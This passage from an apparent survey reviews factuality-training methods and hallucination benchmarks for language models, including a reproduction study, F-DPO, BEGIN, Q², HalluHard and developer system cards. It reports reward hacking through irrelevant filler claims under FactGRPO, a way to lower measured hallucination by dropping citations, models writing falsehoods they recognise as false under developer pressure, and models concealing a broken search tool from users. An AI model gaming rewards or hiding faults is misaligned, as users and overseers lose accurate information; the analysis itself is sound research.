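Amatya and colleagues applied every method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They tested it on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and all 817 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. For long answers, they used 495 requests for biographies and 253 factual instructions from AlpacaEval (Alpaca-Fact), and scored the replies with VeriScore. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and refusal rates.

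| | TruthfulQA, right | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | Biographies, claim precision | Alpaca-Fact, claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality training | 41.6% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 3.2% | 11.7% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 3.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 5.2% | 53.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
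| FAITH | 17.0% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 37.4% | 10.1% |

None of the methods improved the model substantially, and two made it much worse. FactGRPO lowered its TruthfulQA score by about 18 points, and FAITH lowered it by about 25. On SimpleQA, the original model declined to answer 81% of the questions, which was sensible given how few it could answer. It declined 41% after FactGRPO and none after FAITH, so both retrained models gave far more wrong answers than the original.

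Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both appeared on biographies after Amatya and colleagues had removed irrelevant claims. FactGRPO raised the F1 score, calculated with a target of 20 supported claims, from 32.5 to 34.2. This gain is small and loses significance if the target is 23. FAITH raised claim precision from 28.3% to 37.2%, but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims, and their F1 score was 3.6.

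The rewards and preference losses had little effect. Every method except FactAlign, which starts from an already tuned model, begins with a round of ordinary fine-tuning, and Amatya and colleagues also tested the models after that round alone. Adding the reward or preference stage moved accuracy on short questions by no more than 0.7 points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than 3 points. After fine-tuning alone, TruthfulQA scores were already 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH, so the harm came from the likelihood loss on unsuitable examples.

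### True claims that do not answer the question

FactGRPO's reward encourages the padding that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had tried to prevent. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term apologised for having no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. The factual part of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of a possible 1. The relevance term would have lowered the answer's reward by at most 0.1 compared with a relevant one. Across all the biographies, the reward rose with the number of such filler claims.

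Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their results are stronger evidence of a flaw in the reward than of training making the model worse. Filler claims occur in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which is at the bottom of the range for the methods that give long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowers FactGRPO's count of supported claims by 1.1 per biography, compared with 1.4 for the original model. The training run was short and the reward barely rose, so the model had little chance to exploit the flaw. The published ablations are better evidence of exploitation, because precision and detail improved there while the win rate fell to 36.9%.

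KnowRL and FAITH have a different problem on long answers, because their rewards are designed for short questions with a reference answer. On open requests, two of KnowRL's three reward terms provide no signal. The model never produced the expected format, and the fact checker looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which fails when the input is a question. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the original model's (29.8 versus 27.6) but fewer supported ones (11.3 versus 12.0).

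FAITH's reward accepts an answer that contains the reference answer or is part of it. If the reference for Henry's date of birth is "17 August 1977", the answer "1977" passes. This can favour brevity, but fine-tuning explains FAITH's brevity better. The fine-tuning examples were all short answers to quiz-like questions, and training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3 before the reward came into use.

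Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. Only FactAlign's and FactGRPO's rewards ranked their own model's answers first, and FactGRPO's did so only because the other models failed its format check. FLAME's reward even scored the original model's answers above those of the FLAME-trained model.

### How reliable the scores are

Claim-based scores such as FActScore, the Wikipedia-based measure in the FLAME experiments, and VeriScore depend on scoring choices that can affect the result more than the training method does. VeriScore counts every supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for all methods that produced long answers. VeriScore also counts repeated claims, such as "was a community leader", which it counted twice in one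 biography in nearly the same words. In another biography, it accepted bare song titles as supported claims.

The choice of evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of ten web search results, the original model's precision dropped from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and a true claim counts as false if the chosen source doesn't support it. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from below the original model to above it, and the difference was significant for FactGRPO. The finding of no gain therefore depends partly on which source is used to check the claims.

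The F1 score requires a target number of claims, which has no natural value. The same biographies from the original model score 44.2 with a target of 5 and 33.1 with a target of 29. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact is 10.1% if replies without any claims count as zero and 78.1% if they are excluded. Two runs of VeriScore on the same replies extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them.

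Short answers are easier to grade, but the grades still depend on the judge model. When Amatya and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge, up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels changed. The original model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH still scored far lower, at 29.4% and 18.6%.

To check VeriScore, two members of the team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other on whether the web evidence supported a claim in 78% of cases, so the task is hard for people too. Where they agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, which suggests that VeriScore tends to underestimate precision. If the same rates held for all biographies, a measured precision of 35% would mean an actual precision of about 57%.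 This is only a rough estimate because the sample was deliberately balanced between accepted and rejected claims.

The filter for irrelevant claims errs in a similar way. The two annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so filler is probably less common than the filtered scores suggest.

### How fair the comparison is

The test could detect gains of the published size. A change of 1.7 points was statistically significant on one measure, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had reported an average gain of 23 points in precision. But Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and updated only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, whereas some of the original teams had updated the whole model. FactGRPO again received about a tenth of its published amount of training.

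FLAME's central idea is that a model should learn from its own replies to factual instructions, but in the common test Llama-3.1 learned from Llama 2's replies, left over from the earlier reproduction. Lin and colleagues' findings suggest that this could easily cancel the benefit. Dong and colleagues define FAITH's task as giving short factual answers, but Amatya and colleagues tested it on biographies because the FAITH paper presents it as a way to make language models more factual in general. The focus on short answers is a weaker excuse for FAITH's poor results on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.

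Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code, but only the FAITH team replied before publication. It sent the training data for the retrieval step, too late for the experiments, and confirmed that it had lost one of the configuration files. The original results for the other methods still stand, but they are based mostly on automatic scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different checking models for training and testing to make their result less circular, and they acknowledge that no people verified it.

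### Correcting preference labels

The comparison did not include a sixth method, F-DPO, which Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues describe in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (January 2026). The paper addresses a common fault in preference data. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, people may prefer a confident, elaborate reply that names Sydney to the single word "Canberra". DPO would then train the model to give the false answer.

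F-DPO labels each reply as factual or hallucinated and makes two changes. If the preferred reply is hallucinated and the other is factual, it swaps them. It also raises the bar for pairs that differ in factuality. Write $m$ for the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, and $\Delta h$ for a number that is 1 if only the worse reply is hallucinated and 0 if both replies have the same label. The loss becomes

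$$L_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a pair that differs in factuality gets about twice the push of an ordinary pair at the start of training, where $m = 0$. At $m = 50$, the push on an ordinary pair has fallen to less than 1% of its maximum, while the push on a pair that differs in factuality is still at 99%. The method therefore keeps separating factual replies from hallucinated ones long after DPO would have almost stopped.

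Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open models on 45,000 pairs, including some in which a language model had inserted errors into correct replies. GPT-4o-mini then scored new replies from 0 to 10, and those scoring below 5 counted as hallucinations.

| Hallucinated replies | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
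| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO made most of these models worse, and F-DPO did better than standard DPO on every one. But Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more after F-DPO than before it, contrary to the abstract's claim of consistent improvement over the original models. The two changes usually helped separately as well as together. For Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 8.0% with standard DPO, 3.6% with only swapping added, 3.2% with only the higher bar added, and 0.8% with both.

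GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may have learned to match its judgments, including its mistakes. Its scores correlated with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but the training labels and the grades can still share errors. The multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA is a better test because it needs no judge. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on it from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. With 500 questions, the improvement is probably real, but choosing the true answer from a list is easier than producing it. In the same model's written answers, overlap with the reference answers fell slightly. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to more cautious and concise replies. Such replies can raise a factuality score without giving the user more information, as FAITH's three-word biographies show.

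## Measuring hallucination in conversation

Replies in a longer conversation are harder to check than the answer to a standalone request for a biography, where a checker can treat nearly every sentence as a factual claim. Conversational replies contain opinions, questions and small talk, which need no evidence. They also refer to earlier turns, so the evidence for a statement may be something the user said. A model's mistakes become part of its input for the next turn, where it may build on them.

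Researchers disagree about how to treat opinions. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri and colleagues told annotators to count personal stories and opinions as unsupported. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a metric that tries to ignore them. A model that loses points for every opinion should stop claiming to love surfing, but it may also stop making the friendly remarks that keep a conversation going.

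### Three checks on one reply

Suppose a user mentions being born in 1987 and later asks about Thierry Henry. The model's evidence is the sentence "Henry was born in 1977 in Les Ulis, near Paris." The model replies, "I love him! He was born in Paris in 1977, ten years before you." The birthplace is wrong, and changing "in Paris" to "near Paris" would correct it. The table shows how ideal versions of three common checks would score the original and corrected replies.

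| Check | "in Paris" (wrong) | "near Paris" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge F1 | 50 | 50 |
| Does the evidence entail the whole reply? | No | No |
| Claim precision, all four statements | 25% | 50% |
| Claim precision, ignoring the opinion | 33% | 67% |
| Claim precision, ignoring the opinion and using the earlier turn as evidence | 67% | 100% |

Word overlap is the same before and after the correction, because six of the reply's 14 words occur in the evidence either way. Both versions score 50, well above the 35.9 that Shuster and colleagues measured for human replies, so both look well grounded. The entailment check rejects both, since a sentence about Henry can't imply the speaker's feelings or the user's age. Only the claim-by-claim check separates the two replies, but its score for the correct one ranges from 50% to 100% depending on what it counts and which evidence it has. Amatya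 and colleagues found other problems with claim-based scores on single requests.

### Testing the measures against human labels

Real checkers also make mistakes, and Dziri and colleagues built the BEGIN benchmark to find out which ones. It contains 12,288 replies from GPT-2, T5, DoHA and T5 with control codes, each trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Three annotators compared each reply with its evidence and labelled it as fully supported, as containing unsupported information, or as generic, like "I don't know about that". The researchers had also wanted to separate contradictions from unsupported additions and off-topic remarks, but people in a pilot study could not do this reliably.

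Agreement with the three simpler labels was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, where 1 is perfect). By majority vote, 70.1% of the replies contained unsupported information, 23.5% were fully supported and 6.4% were generic. In one conversation, the evidence named Ringo Starr and George Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine* and separately gave the number of Pokémon episodes. DoHA replied that Starr had created Pokémon and Carlin had directed it. A check on names alone would accept this reply because both names occur in the evidence.

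The researchers then scored the replies with eight automatic measures. Supported replies usually scored highest, but measures of word overlap and similarity in meaning typically scored generic replies below unsupported ones. Using such a measure as a reward would therefore train a model to make up an answer instead of replying "I don't know."

Copied text distorted the scores from these measures, as it did those from entailment classifiers. On average, unsupported replies full of copied text scored higher than supported replies in new words. FaithDial's workers had to write supported replies in their own words, so these measures would undervalue the kind of reply that models learn from that dataset.

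The measures also worked less well when the evidence was long. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, where it is much longer than in Wizard of Wikipedia, supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones. Most dialogue experiments on added loss terms used Wizard of Wikipedia or its rewritten version, where the measures work best. A developer whose system retrieves whole pages can't assume the measures will work as well on that system.

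Entailment classifiers' scores depended heavily on their training data. When Dziri and colleagues trained T5 on Dialogue NLI, the source of the contradictions in the first unlikelihood experiments, it scored an F1 of 25.6 out of 100. Training on the general dataset MNLI raised the score to 34.6, and training on about 8,000 examples made for this task raised it to 45.9, the best result of any classifier. The researchers made the unsupported examples by swapping the subject and object of an evidence sentence, replacing names or verbs, negating human replies, or taking replies from other conversations. Part of the gain probably comes from labels that fit the task.

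BEGIN tests only one of the difficulties specific to conversation, which is that replies can include opinions and small talk. Its annotators saw only the evidence and the preceding turn, so a reply that correctly recalled something from five turns earlier would have counted as unsupported.

### Checking replies by asking questions

Honovich and colleagues tried to make a checker less dependent on shared words. Their metric, Q², works in four steps:

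1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. For each phrase, a language model writes a question to which that phrase is the answer.
3. Another model answers the question from the evidence, or reports that the evidence contains no answer.
4. An entailment classifier compares the two answers. The question scores 1 if they match or the evidence's answer implies the reply's, and 0 if they conflict or the evidence has no answer. In unclear cases, the score is their word overlap.

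The reply's score is the average over its questions. The program discards questions about "I", "you", "my" or "your" to leave out opinions. It also discards any question that the answering model gets wrong when given the reply itself.

In one example, the evidence calls the giant panda a "conservation reliant vulnerable species", and a dialogue model replies that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Nearly all the important words match, but the answer to "What are they reliant on?" is "vulnerable species" according to the reply and "conservation" according to the evidence, so the question scores 0. A developer can also use the questions to see which part of the reply is wrong, which a single entailment label doesn't show.

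Three of the researchers labelled 1,088 replies from two Wizard of Wikipedia systems, and agreed closely on a sample of 100 (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85). They tested Q² on 300 consistent and 300 inconsistent replies, treating a score above 0.5 as consistent. It classified 77.3% of them correctly, compared with 65.3% for an entailment classifier applied to the whole reply. Q² was right about 86.7% of the inconsistent replies but only 67.9% of the consistent ones. Honovich and colleagues suggest using the metric to improve dialogue models, but a reward based on this threshold would penalise almost a third of the consistent replies.

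Q² did much better at ranking whole systems. The researchers simulated systems in which 5% to 25% of the replies were inconsistent, and the metric's average correlation with the human labels was 0.98, compared with 0.88 for word overlap. Averaging over hundreds of replies cancels out many individual mistakes.

However, the simulated systems drew on the same pool of replies and differed only in their share of errors. Real training methods also change how long replies are and how much they copy. Control codes, for example, increase copying, and BEGIN shows that Q² gives copied text higher scores. The 0.98 therefore probably overstates how well the metric can compare training methods.

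Several of the metric's errors came from features of conversation. One model's reply was that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue. The evidence supported the second part, but the program also generated the question "What is purple?" and took "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, so a faithful reply lost points. Pronouns also caused errors, because a question about "he" makes no sense without the earlier turn that names him.

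The program found no usable question for about 20% of randomly chosen replies and fell back on an ordinary entailment check. This happened for only 6% to 8% of replies in the main test sample, which left out faithful replies that were pure small talk. The metric would therefore probably do worse on an ordinary conversation than its test results suggest.

### HalluHard

BEGIN and Q² check single replies against a short passage. HalluHard (Fan et al., February 2026) follows a three-turn conversation in which the model has to cite its own sources. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support it. This criterion differs from both faithfulness and factuality, since a true claim with the wrong citation also fails.

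The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an existing test of legal research tools. A typical one is whether a court would admit a witness's testimony about what the defendant said the night before a crime. A language model wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. After each answer, another language model writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation.

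Outside programming, the judge program extracts claims that have a citation and searches the web for the cited source. It fetches the full text, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A language model then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If the evidence is insufficient, the program can search again, up to five times in all.

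An example from Fan and colleagues shows why reading the full source matters. A model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that this test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is correct, but the test was designed to use questions whose answers should not change over time. A checker that only looked up the title would accept the claim.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on whether a source supported a claim in 92.5% of cases. The judge program matched their joint verdict in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for an older checker that reads only search snippets. A disagreement of 12% matters little when a model hallucinates in 85% of its claims, but it matters a good deal when the rate is 30%. The students also checked only one of the four subjects.

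The judge is deliberately strict. It fails a reference if any detail of the citation is wrong, such as the year, and it counts a partly supported claim as unsupported. But the program skips claims without a citation, so a model could lower its measured hallucination rate by leaving citations off its least certain claims, even though the instructions require citations.

### Wrong sources and unsupported claims

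Fan and colleagues report how often each kind of failure occurs, but a claim with an invented source usually fails both tests. Subtracting the wrong references from the total gives the share of claims with a real source that does not support them:

| Research questions | Source wrong or missing | Real source, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
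| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both GPT-5.2 and Opus. The share of claims that misrepresent a real source halved for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cites more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, whose PDFs the models could not open. The gap between the two models may therefore be due more to which sources they use than to how well they read them.

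The benefit of search also varied by subject:

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

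Opus improved by more than 50 points on research and medicine and by 12 on law. It got slightly worse on programming, though with 600 answers that change could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 did not improve on law.

The average is a rough guide because it mixes two units. The judge counts separate claims in every subject except programming, where it marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains a single invented package, function or argument. All the models in the published results came out in 2025, so the roughly 30% rate for Opus 4.5 with search does not describe the models most people use in late 2026.

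### Errors in later turns

Hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. They counted how often a wrong reference from the first turn reappeared in research conversations. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 wrong references (20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

Repeated references can therefore explain only a small part of Opus's errors in later turns. A model can build on a false claim without repeating its citation, which this count would miss. But later questions may also be harder, because the program that writes them has instructions to be specific. To separate these explanations, researchers could correct the first answer in half of the conversations and then ask the same follow-up question in all of them. Fan and colleagues did not run this test.

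In programming, however, rates fell in later turns. Programming conversations tend to start with a broad request and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent things. This suggests that the rise in the other subjects depends on what the follow-up questions ask for and not just on the number of turns.

In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about real but obscure artworks and papers and about invented ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the real ones. The researchers suspect that models guess about real items because those items left some trace in the training text. If so, a test that uses only invented names will make models look better at abstaining than they are.

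### What developers report

Developers' own tests and other benchmarks can give very different hallucination rates for the same model. The news site Aigazine reports that OpenAI found errors in 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and at least one major error in 5.8% of its replies. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access graded the replies. On HalluHard, the same model averaged a hallucination rate of 38.2%, even with web search. The results are compatible because HalluHard asks for detailed claims about specialised subjects and also fails true claims with faulty citations. Users can't infer from either rate how often the model will make errors on other kinds of questions.

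OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, based on conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. The test measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI says that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. It also warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in normal use.

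Choosing the conversations this way can favour a new model. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, but mostly different questions. If the test contains only questions that the older model got wrong, the newer one will seem far more accurate. The effect on the comparison with Sol depends on how many of the reported errors were Sol's. The share of reported errors that Astra repeats has the same bias, and it does not count new errors that replace old ones.

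Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, uses AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model answers from memory. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 for right answers minus wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. This was slightly below the earlier Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error. The new model abstained less often and gave more right and more wrong answers.

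The company that created this test also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines it as the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly:

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Abstained | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 25% |

Both models give the same number of wrong answers, but the more accurate one has twice the hallucination rate. The rate measures how a model behaves on questions it can't answer correctly, not how often a user will read something false. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, which covers models from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Neither ranking alone shows which model makes the fewest errors.

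These tests concern facts about the world, but some of the developers' other tests come closer to measuring faithfulness in conversation. In Anthropic's automated audit, AI investigators ran about 4,100 investigations of each model, usually holding many simulated conversations in each. One score covers "input hallucination", in which the model misrepresents a file, a tool's output or something the user said earlier. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous Claude models. Unlike BEGIN, the audit covers references to earlier turns, but it selects for difficult situations and relies on other models to run the conversations.

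Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on a different test in the same document. The test measures whether a model will contradict its stated beliefs when a user or developer pushes it to. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to follow a developer's instruction to write, for example, that the Moon landing was faked, even when its reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false. More knowledge or better retrieval would not prevent this kind of falsehood.

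OpenAI also gives models a task that needs a web search while the search tool is broken, and counts how often the final reply doesn't mention the fault. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI classes the omission as deception rather than hallucination, so comparing only hallucination figures would miss it.

### Comparing training objectives

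Hardly any of these tests can show what a particular loss term or reward achieves. The system cards compare successive models, and developers usually change the data, the network and several stages of training between them. HalluHard compares finished products. Turning on reasoning at the lowest setting reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions from 46.4% to 28.8%, but this changes how the model runs, not its training. The two systems in the Q² study differed in their architecture and training data.

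BEGIN comes closest, because it includes T5 both with and without control codes. With the codes, 30.8% of replies contained unsupported information. The other three systems averaged about 83%, assuming each contributed roughly a quarter of the replies. Because people labelled these replies, the result avoids the circular scoring in the original experiment on control codes. However, the result still reflects the whole method, which gives the model extra input during both training and use.

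The 30.8% is also hard to reconcile with the other audit by Dziri and colleagues, in which GPT-2 with control codes hallucinated in an average of 56% of its replies on the same three datasets. The two audits used different networks and annotators, and BEGIN puts bland replies in a separate category. That category could matter a great deal, because a method that made a model vaguer would lower the share of unsupported replies without adding any supported ones.

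A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same data, adding the new loss term to only one. Amatya and colleagues did something similar when they tested models before and after the reward stage, but only on single requests. For conversations, researchers would also have to fix the follow-up questions in advance. In HalluHard, each follow-up depends on the model's previous answer, so two models that start with the same question may get different questions by the second turn.
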